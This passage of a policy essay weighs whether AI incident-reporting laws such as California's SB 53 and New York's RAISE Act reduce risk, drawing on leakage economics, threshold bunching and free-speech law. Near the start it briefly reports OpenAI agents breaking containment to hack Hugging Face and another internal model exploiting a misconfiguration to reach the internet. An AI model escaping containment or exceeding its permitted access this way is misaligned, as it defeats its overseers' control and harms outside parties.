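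Koonin goes further and writes that a bedroom or a bunker can now be a laboratory. This is plausible for somebody who runs or modifies a downloaded model, but not for somebody training a frontier model. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Koonin's own example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters. If its developer used 15 trillion tokens of text, training would take

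6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a sixteenth of the threshold. Such a model could still be dangerous, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with slightly less compute. But it takes a cluster of many chips, which few people have in a bedroom. Small outsiders therefore depend largely on models that well-funded developers have published or failed to protect, and a report from one of those developers could say something about what the outsiders will soon be able to do.

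Some of the risk also comes from the developers that the rules cover. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. In September another internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. Lorica (2026) writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Lorica is wary of new regulation and considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low, but he would require laboratories to report serious incidents involving internal models.

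These cases show that regulated firms can cause serious incidents, but not how much of the total risk comes from those firms. Journalists and security researchers watch OpenAI closely, whereas a thief who successfully uses a stolen model may never attract attention.

### Whether a government can find or compel them

Koonin is right that California cannot fine a company with no people or assets within its reach, and that no American state can inspect a foreign military programme. He is less convincing when he claims that a domestic laboratory could escape the rules by relocating, distributing its work or publishing its model weights.

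A laboratory that moves abroad still wants American customers. One definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", wording that does not depend on where the developer is based. To escape a duty worded this way, the company would have to stop serving the American market as well as move abroad.

SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so they apply however many data centres a training run uses. Spreading the run over several may hide it from someone monitoring large clusters of chips, but a developer that conceals a run is evading the law, and its own engineers will know. Publishing the weights doesn't release the original developer from its duties either, but it does put later users beyond the developer's control, so Koonin's point about open weights is a good one where the worry is misuse.

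Koonin's comparison with banks also understates how much AI laboratories depend on governments. When the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models out of public use, Anthropic did not relocate. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate large AI developers as corporate entities, as American law already regulates firms in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. He must also expect most laboratories to tolerate some supervision, or his own documentation requirement would drive them away.

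A rule that covers only some companies can still drive customers to the others. In 2024 the Commerce Department was considering a separate rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that if only American cloud companies had to report on AI models, developers, including "both good and bad actors", might switch to foreign ones. CSET proposed agreeing common requirements with allies.

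Some actors are outside the rules only because legislators excluded them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 excluded models below the compute threshold, exempted risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend such changes to the legislature. If the legislature amended the law again, California could find the small developers it left out and compel them to comply.

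### Whether the firms that report were already careful

Critics can support this premise by quoting the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote that the bill "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. Rinehart quotes the remark and adds that leading companies were already building content filters and real-time monitoring, so the market was moving ahead of the law. Rinehart was criticising a draft that required annual audits and banned "unreasonably" risky releases. The enacted law does not require audits, which makes it even easier for a careful firm to comply without changing much.

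But in the rest of his sentence, Bores said he wanted to stop any company from profiting by skimping on safety or dropping its plan. He was comparing what a firm does now with what it might do later, when a rival is about to release a better model and a safety test would take three more weeks. A firm that would otherwise skip the test may think again if the law makes it publish and follow a plan that includes it, and a firm that would have run it anyway loses nothing. Sixteen months after Rinehart's article, another AEI publication, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), took a similar view. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

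Reporting laws may not bind the developers they cover very firmly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reports a complaint that the Californian and New York laws have no mechanism for proactively checking whether laboratories follow their own frameworks. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that the state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and proposes independent tests of the models. Without audits, a developer might be able to skip a promised test unnoticed. This weakens the supporters' case, but it doesn't show that the developer was careful to begin with.

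The OpenAI incidents are also evidence against the premise, if "careful" means careful enough. OpenAI had a safety framework and a large security staff, and its agents still hacked another company. At most, the sponsor's remark shows that firms already did much of what the law requires.

### What reporting costs

The premise that reporting is a burden is true almost by definition, because every report takes somebody's time. Rinehart asked several language models to estimate the work required under the draft RAISE Act, and their estimates for the first year came to roughly one full-time employee. Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, testifying to a House subcommittee against a patchwork of state AI laws, quoted the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can handle it and small ones can't. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act address much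 of this concern.

Business groups raised little objection to the principle of reporting when the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024. CCIA (2024), a computer and communications trade association, supported the aim of safe and reliable models and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them annually. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed the compute threshold and worried about the burden on open-source projects, but conceded that "knowledge is power" and that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities. These groups wanted a less burdensome or better-targeted rule, and less frequent reports would have met many of their objections.

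### Insufficient, useless or counterproductive

Critics often conflate three conclusions. A rule is *insufficient* if serious risk remains even when every covered developer complies, *useless* if it makes nobody safer, and *counterproductive* if it makes people less safe.

| Conclusion | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | Much of the risk comes from actors who will not report (premise 1), and the rule cannot reach them (premise 2) |
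| Useless | The rule cannot reach outsiders (premise 2), the firms that report were already careful (premise 3), and nobody else can use their reports |
| Counterproductive | The costs (premise 4) are high enough to hold back careful firms or shift work to less careful ones, and the resulting harm exceeds any good the rule does |

Evidence about how much of the risk comes from outsiders supports only the claim that reporting rules are insufficient. Suppose covered developers have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in some period and outsiders independently have a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 per cent. If a reporting rule halves the covered developers' risk and leaves the outsiders' risk unchanged, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or just under 6 per cent. The numbers are invented and the halving is generous, but the example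 shows how a rule can leave most of the danger in place and still be worth having. If the same rule raised the outsiders' risk from 5 to 6 per cent, the whole gain would disappear.

The original argument concludes that the rule costs money and achieves nothing, which would make it wasteful but not dangerous. A critic who calls it dangerous has to explain how the costs lead to harm. Thierer does so when he compares a patchwork of state rules to "shooting ourselves in the foot" in a race with China. Koonin similarly writes that regulation that slows Western developers more than others "is not a safety policy". Both describe a burden large enough to change who leads in AI. One extra employee at a company with half a billion dollars in revenue is unlikely to do that, but licensing or a long delay before release might.

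Koonin himself considers domestic reporting insufficient but still worth requiring. Its insufficiency can equally be a reason for stricter rules, as California concluded in September 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom responded to alarm over the rogue AI incidents by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

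### Does the argument prove too much?

Supporters of reporting duties reply that the same reasoning would make the whole criminal code pointless, because every law has people who break it. Burglars ignore the law against burglary, and most people who obey it never planned to commit one, but that is not a reason to repeal it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, applies a version of this reply to foreign competitors. American AI companies can already be liable for fraud, libel and trespass, and nobody proposes suspending those laws until China applies similar ones to its own companies. American law prevents harm in America whatever China does. Koonin points out that countries break their climate promises, but Sunstein argues that a country that cuts its own emissions gets some of the benefit even if others do nothing. Both can be right, because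 a domestic rule can help even if a treaty fails.

Sunstein adds the condition that domestic rules must not be counterproductive. A rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could do harm if it also held back the AI that defends against them. One of his readers, Matt Reardon, objected that the current debate is more about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risk than about whether any sensible AI rule exists. A reporting duty falls well short of that strength, so Reardon's objection again supports the charge that such duties are insufficient.

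Critics have a better answer to the comparison with crime, which is that a reporting rule depends on the developer's cooperation. The police may find a body and catch the killer without his help, and the prospect of prison deters others. If a developer stays silent, the government receives no information and may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Sunstein's examples of fraud and trespass have the same limitation, because those offences usually leave a victim who can complain, whereas a model's undisclosed ability to design a pathogen has no victim until somebody uses it.

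The reply to this argument is that a reporting duty changes the legal position of anyone who stays silent and of their colleagues. Suppose the managers of a covered developer in California discover that thieves have stolen a model and used it to injure people, and decide to tell nobody. Without a reporting duty, their silence might be lawful, and an engineer who disclosed the theft could seem merely disloyal. Under SB 53, their silence breaks the law, and the state can fine a large developer for it. The engineer has a specific violation to report and an office to report it to, so the government can learn about the theft from her even if the company says nothing.

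How well this works depends on the details of the law. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a think tank's comment on the 2024 federal proposal, asked the Commerce Department to add a voluntary channel for individual employees and outside parties. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law protects only staff who work on such risks, so an engineer in another department who discovered the theft by chance would have to rely on other laws.

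The reply also works only if the government can enforce its rules against the employer. It works against a Californian company that hides an incident, because local staff can disclose the incident and the state can collect fines from the company. It does little about a foreign laboratory whose employees have no reporting duty to cite, or about a criminal who uses a downloaded model alone, because he has no colleagues who could report him.

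## When a rule with partial coverage helps and when it backfires

A reporting rule that can't reach a foreign laboratory or a lone criminal is insufficient, but it makes people less safe only if it increases the danger somewhere. It would most likely do that through *displacement*, the movement of activity from covered to uncovered actors because of a rule. Economists call this leakage and have studied it mainly in banking and pollution control, where regulators have dealt with actors outside their rules for much longer than in AI.

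### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that almost any system of financial rules has the same problem at its boundary. A rule with a real effect stops banks from doing something profitable. Returns inside the boundary then fall relative to those just outside it, so customers and investors move their business there.

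The banks then follow their customers. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart co-wrote, gives the example of commercial banks that set up hedge funds and separate investment companies during the credit boom before 2007. When panic came, investors moved their money from the unprotected companies to protected banks. The companies had to sell assets in a hurry, which made the crisis worse. Business can be more dangerous after it moves, because firms outside the rules tell regulators less and may manage their risks badly.

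In the early 1970s, British controls on the main banks left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the rules. The property market collapsed in autumn 1973, and the fringe banks collapsed with it. The Bank of England felt obliged to rescue the sounder ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks.

Displacement doesn't always trouble a regulator. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office development, and British regulators were relieved that the risk had gone elsewhere. An AI regulator can't count on displacement to remove the risk, since a model trained abroad can still help someone attack a hospital in California.

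The report on financial regulation adds that if banks aren't looking for ways around a rule, the rule may be having no effect. This makes it hard to argue that AI reporting duties are both ineffective and ruinous. A careful developer has little reason to leave over a duty that requires nothing new of it, unless the paperwork itself is expensive.

Goodhart and his co-authors advise drawing the boundary of financial regulation where customers are unlikely to switch from one side to the other. By that standard, a rule on frontier models is safer when no model outside the rule is nearly as good as those it covers. But American companies already find Chinese open-weight models good enough for routine work.

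### Fowlie's power stations

In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009), Meredith Fowlie simulated a market-based limit on carbon dioxide from California's electricity sector. California buys some of its power from other states, so a limit on Californian plants alone would raise their costs and give an advantage to exempt plants across the border. In the simulation, this partial limit achieved about a third of the emissions reduction of a limit that covered every producer, at more than twice the cost per ton.

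In the terms used for AI rules, the partial limit was insufficient and expensive but not counterproductive, because total emissions still fell. A partial limit falls short partly because exempt plants have no reason to clean up and partly because they produce more. The effect of that extra production depends on how dirty the exempt plants are. A coal plant emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as a gas plant for the same electricity, so replacing Californian gas power with coal power from elsewhere would roughly double the emissions from that electricity.

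Economists often express leakage as a rate, the rise in emissions outside the rule divided by the fall inside it. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25 to 30 per cent or more for steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme. At 30 per cent, global emissions fall by 70 per cent of the reduction made by the covered steelworks. A rate above 100 per cent means the rule has increased total emissions. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions*, an account of later research on regional climate policies, describes this as a real possibility.

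### A simple model of displacement

The same reasoning works for any kind of harm. The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a rule cuts the harm from each unit of covered activity by a fraction *e*. A share *s* of the covered activity moves outside, where each unit does *k* times as much harm as it did before the rule. If covered activity caused one unit of harm at the start, it now causes

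(1 − s)(1 − e) + sk

The first part is the harm from activity that stayed, and *sk* is the harm from activity that moved. The rule reduces total harm if the sum is less than 1, which is true when

s < e / (k − 1 + e)

If a rule makes covered activity 15 per cent safer (*e* = 0.15) and activity that moves becomes twice as harmful, the rule helps as long as less than about 13 per cent of the activity moves. If activity that moves becomes five times as harmful, the break-even share drops to about 3.6 per cent. If critics are right that covered firms were already as careful as they will ever be, *e* is zero, and any movement to a more dangerous place does harm.

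The formula leaves out the share of risk that was outside the rule from the beginning, because that share affects only the size of the result. Suppose covered developers cause 80 of 100 units of harm, 5 per cent of their activity moves and becomes twice as harmful, and the rule cuts harm from the rest by 15 per cent. Harm from formerly covered activity falls from 80 to 72.6, and the total falls from 100 to 92.6. If covered developers had caused only 20 units, the same rule would have reduced the total to 98.15. The rule helps in both cases, but the second reduction would be hard to notice. If most of the danger lies outside a rule, the rule can do only limited good, but showing that it does harm requires evidence of displacement.

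In the example with 80 covered units, harm covered by the rule falls by 15.4 units and harm outside it rises by 8. The leakage rate is 52 per cent, well above the low end of the estimate for European steel, but the rule is still worth having if its costs are modest.

Stricter rules usually change conduct more, but they also push more activity outside their coverage. The next table compares a light rule, a reporting duty, with a strict one, licensing, again with 80 of 100 units covered. The reporting duty makes covered activity 5 per cent safer and drives out 0.5 per cent of it, while licensing makes it 40 per cent safer and drives out 10 per cent.

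| Rule | Total harm if moved activity is twice as harmful | Total harm if it is five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting duty | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| Licensing | 79.2 | 103.2 |

Licensing is much better than the reporting duty in one column but worse than doing nothing in the other, while the reporting duty does a little good in both. A government that can't estimate how dangerous displaced activity would be therefore has some reason to start with reporting, although it gives up most of the possible benefit.

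*k* probably varies a lot between kinds of outside actor. A start-up that trains a slightly smaller model under similar safeguards might be no more dangerous than before, in which case *k* is about 1 and the rule helps unless all the activity moves. A developer that responds to the rule by publishing its model's weights loses control of the model, so *k* could be far above 5.

### What the model leaves out

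The model counts only changes in conduct, not the value of what a government learns from the reports. Suppose covered developers cause 20 of the 100 units of harm. If warnings based on their reports cut the other 80 units by 2 per cent, they prevent 1.6 units, almost as much as the 1.85 that the rule prevents through conduct and displacement together. As the share of harm from outside the rule grows, information becomes more valuable relative to better conduct.

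A rule that slows the leading developers also has effects that the model does not include. It would slow companies that distil leading models or wait for others to publish new methods, which would reduce harm from actors outside the rule. But independent rivals would catch up, and defenders would have less time to use the best models before attackers had similar ones.

Finally, the model covers only a single moment. Firms may need years to find a way to avoid a rule, so a displacement rate that looks harmless at first can grow. Governments also learn, and can redraw the rule's boundary, as Britain did in 1979.

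### Backfiring when nobody moves

A partial rule can also reduce safety in ways other than displacement. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a general developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both invest in safety and share the revenue from the finished product. They found that a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the product less safe.

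In a small version of the model, two companies each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pay the square of the safety they add. With no rule, each adds 0.5, because beyond that point extra safety costs the company more than it earns. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

Now the government requires the specialist to bring the product up to 0.9. The general developer can add nothing, since the specialist must make up the difference. The general developer then earns 0.9 at no cost, which is more than 0.75. The specialist pays 0.81 to earn 0.9, so it makes a profit of 0.09 and stays in business. The finished product is less safe than it was without the rule.

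The outcome changes if the government sets standards for both companies. When the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the specialist must bring the product to 1.2, each adds 0.6 and earns a profit of 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

California and New York place their reporting duties on the general developer. Laufer and colleagues warn about a different arrangement, closer to regulating only how hospitals or employers use AI. Koonin would add mandatory disclosure by laboratories to such a policy, but disclosure isn't a safety standard, and Laufer and colleagues' model doesn't show that it would restore the general developer's incentive to invest.

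### Stopping just below the threshold

A firm can also avoid a rule without moving, by staying small. The best-known example is French labour law, under which many duties begin when a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and send the government a detailed report on its labour contracts every month. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

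Firms also tended to stay just below the line. About 12 per cent of those with 49 employees had 49 again the next year, compared with 4 per cent of firms that had 47. The firms just below the line were unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some good companies had chosen not to grow. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

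Gourio and Roys (2012) explained the same spike differently in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, attributing it to a one-off cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 per cent. They estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent. A conspicuous spike therefore doesn't prove that a rule is very costly, because even a small cost can keep a firm at 49 employees if hiring one more would add little profit.

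Some of the firms that appeared small may have under-reported their size. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer staff than they had rose from about 50 to 70 per cent around the threshold, and firms tended to under-report by just enough to reach 49. Nobody checked the declared number closely, yet it largely determined which firms complied. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent once the declared size passed 49.

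On this evidence, much of the apparent avoidance was evasion. Garicano and colleagues had also noticed a smaller spike in payroll data, but they thought their estimate held because it rested mainly on there being fewer firms of every size above the threshold. The dispute matters for AI because avoidance and evasion need different remedies. A lower threshold could catch a developer that really stops its training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would do nothing about one that uses twice as much and reports that figure, which regulators can't yet check.

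A precise threshold makes both responses easier. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) hypothesizes that firms will search for the limit of any rule they can compute exactly, and will search again when a regulator moves it. A compute threshold is such a rule, and Ansari notes that distillation may make it easier to stay below.

Bunching below a threshold can be beneficial. Goodhart and his co-authors would have welcomed hedge funds shrinking to escape supervision, since a small fund can go bankrupt without bringing down a market. A compute threshold would have the same benefit if smaller training runs reliably produced harmless models, but several capable models fall below California's threshold, which suggests that smaller runs don't.

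### Why a firm might report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed when it makes sense for both a company and the government to have the company report its own failures. They proposed charging someone who confesses the same amount they would pay on average if they concealed the failure.

In a simple example, 100 companies handle a toxic chemical and 20 of them have had a spill. An inspector visits one company in ten at random, and a company caught hiding a spill pays $1 million, so hiding one costs $100,000 on average. If the fine for a self-reported spill is $100,000 or slightly less, a company loses nothing by reporting. Companies have the same reason as before to prevent spills, but the inspector now makes eight visits instead of ten, because only the 80 companies that haven't reported a spill need random checks. The regulator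 can also act sooner to limit the damage.

The scheme works only while the inspector keeps visiting companies that report nothing. If there were no chance of discovery, a company could hide a spill without risking a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell accept that some people won't report because they know detection is unlikely, and that others don't realise they have done anything reportable. An AI developer could be in the second group if its model deceived it. The administrative cost of processing reports can also outweigh the savings.

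California's SB 53 partly fits the theory. Incident reports are confidential, so a developer loses less by reporting honestly, but the fines for not reporting are low. A large developer that sees a 5 per cent chance of discovery faces an expected fine of at most $50,000, and could lose far more if an important customer heard about the incident. Higher fines would help, as would making discovery more likely, for example through better protection for whistleblowers.

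The theory is of little use against developers outside the rules, because a hidden laboratory that no inspector can visit has no reason to report itself. Reporting by cooperative firms helps indirectly, because officials who spend less time investigating those firms can spend more time looking for hidden ones.

### Would a reporting duty make a developer leave?

A developer will leave, or stay below a threshold, if complying costs more than escaping. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to add $100 million a year. A licensing process that delays the release by a month would cost it about $8 million. One extra compliance employee, roughly what Rinehart estimated using language models for New York's draft law, might cost $300,000 a year. The revenue figures are invented, but the difference would still be large if they were well off. The company could also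 lose its American customers by leaving.

Developers just below a threshold, by contrast, can avoid the rules without giving up anything they already have. In the main estimate for France by Garicano and colleagues, firms that could profitably employ about 59 people under the rules crossed the threshold and bore the cost. By analogy, a reporting duty might tempt a company with $490 million in revenue to slow its growth for a year, but it would be unlikely to tempt one with several billion.

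The French figures are only a rough guide, because they reflect the effects of works councils and profit-sharing as well as paperwork. Garicano and colleagues also found signs of a small saving that partly offset the cost of crossing the threshold. They suggest that the information firms had to collect for the government may have helped them organise their own staff. A developer that has to keep proper records of its models' failures could benefit similarly.

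Companies have said that rules will drive them away. OpenAI warned of "regulatory arbitrage" in 2025, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that predictions of a "brain drain" to the United States or Dubai are prominent in industry testimony. The paper rejects the belief that safety oversight slows developers prohibitively. Such warnings are weak evidence either way, because a company that wants a lighter rule has a reason to threaten to leave whether or not it would.

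The better-documented cases of displacement in AI involve prohibitions. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models would push users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can audit them. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of banned Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 using false shipping papers. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had forbidden.

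The risk of pushing people outside the rules seems to be a serious objection to bans and long licensing delays, but a much weaker one to reporting duties. People who buy smuggled chips have no lawful way to get them, and employees whose company has banned a tool have no permitted way to use it. A developer with a reporting duty can keep its chips, model and customers if it files the report. This fits Gomes's expectation that even a restriction would drive out fewer people if they had a monitored and affordable alternative.

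## What mandates cost the firms that obey

Even if a reporting duty is too light to drive developers away, it can burden those that stay more than its benefits justify. Opponents say such duties create paperwork, expose secrets, compel speech and favor the largest firms. Some also argue that a duty to report can make a developer less careful. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

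### Money and staff

When the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated that all the newly covered companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on its survey, and that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. A single company doing all of the work would need two or three full-time staff.

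Training a model costs vastly more. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the developer pays

6.9 × 10^7 chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

If compliance staff cost $150 an hour, 333 hours come to about $50,000, or less than 0.05 per cent of the training cost. The full 5,000 hours would come to about 0.5 per cent. The hourly rate and the training cost are both assumptions, but the training cost is similar in scale to the threshold in California's SB 1047. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

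The estimate covers the survey itself, not the safety tests or security measures that a company would describe in it. The deadlines were also tight. A company had 30 days to answer the department's questions, 14 days to fill gaps in an answer and seven days to clarify one. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 and noted that officials would also have to review all this material every quarter.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill written for legislators, gives no estimate of what firms would pay. It shows that the drafters limited the work by letting developers meet their duty to publish a transparency report with a system card, the technical document that leading laboratories already publish alongside a new model. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers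 already followed.

Business groups worried more about penalties than about the hours compliance would take. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the trade association TechNet called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could fine them, and they objected that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The law addresses the last objection by letting developers amend their reports. Legislators had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. But the law has no grace period, so a careful firm that misses a deadline has to rely on the state to waive the fine or keep it small.

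Vague duties can cost far more than these. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of listing the US government's own uses of AI. About 30 Stanford students took more than a year to compile one inventory, because officials across hundreds of agencies disagreed about what counted as AI. When a 2020 executive order later told agencies to publish their own lists, at most half of those with known uses did so. A compute threshold spares developers most of this trouble, since a company knows roughly how many operations it has bought.

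### Do the rules favour large laboratories?

Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. An employee paid for at $300,000 a year costs 0.06 per cent of annual revenue at a company that takes in $500 million, but 6 per cent at one that takes in $5 million. Guha and colleagues found this pattern within the US government, where large agencies compiled their AI inventories but smaller ones struggled to. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of their article, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few rich companies, and applies many of its concerns about licensing to disclosure too.

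Supporters usually reply that the laws exempt small firms. A company that can spend $140 million on one training run is not small in the ordinary sense, and the Commerce Department expected its proposal to have no significant effect on small businesses. In California, a developer that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million publishes only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

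Exemptions, however, recreate the gap that critics complain about. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections to the bill. The business groups then protested that a rule based on a developer's size would miss small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Such a rule can miss those companies, but removing the revenue threshold would not have brought in DeepSeek, because its V3.2 model took less than a twentieth of the compute that California's definition requires. A rule that covered it would also cover many American start-ups, which would revive the objections that led legislators to raise the revenue threshold.

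Large laboratories may also want rules because the rules would burden their competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. This is a good reason to read their proposals closely, but self-interested support doesn't make a rule bad. A rule designed to protect the large laboratories would burden their rivals more than them. SB 53 does roughly the opposite, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest laboratories and most open-weight developers have none. A wish to hold back competitors is a more plausible motive for supporting licensing or restrictions on open-weight models.

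Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 gives a less sinister commercial motive for backing such a law. It argues that without a legal duty, laboratories could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company that already pays for such a programme gains if its rivals must pay too, and in this case the public may also gain.

Incumbents could still benefit in less obvious ways. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the existing laboratories largely determine that consensus. Published frameworks also let each laboratory see how much testing its rivals have promised, which could help them settle on the same low level. Guha and colleagues cite a study of petrol stations in which mandatory price disclosure softened competition by making it easier for operators to coordinate. It is unclear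 whether safety promises work the same way, but the possibility is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the minimum.

### Trade secrets and hazardous details

A report on a dangerous model can do harm if it reaches the wrong reader. The Commerce Department's survey would have put test results on biological weapons and hacking in the same files as each company's security measures and the locations of large computing clusters. Those files would have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The department promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids their release unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

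California requires less. An incident report must give the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The summaries of risk from internal use are more sensitive, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The business groups doubted that this restriction would stop criminals or foreign adversaries, and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirement to submit summaries could make people less safe. They also considered quarterly summaries unnecessary, though the statute lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

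A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The business groups would have preferred no duty to disclose such material at all. An investigator can ask for the stored text to check whether a redaction was justified, but under the rule the groups preferred, nobody could have checked whether a developer had good reason to withhold material.

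Records that companies file with the government can also help their competitors. Guha and colleagues report that businesses have turned the Freedom of Information Act, a law meant to let citizens see government records, into a form of legal corporate espionage. California prevents this by exempting incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records law. The exemption makes companies more willing to report, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking what they submit.

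### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. The result depends heavily on how strictly a court reviews the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards of review.

Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It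 allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test.

Since 2018, courts have applied *Zauderer* less readily. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services, because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they moderated content. A lower court had accepted the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested, however,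 that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies.

A topic does not have to be political to count as controversial. Courts in the same circuit upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones, but they rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer could make the same argument.

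The first test for AI concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He also warned that xAI might still win once the court had heard the full case.

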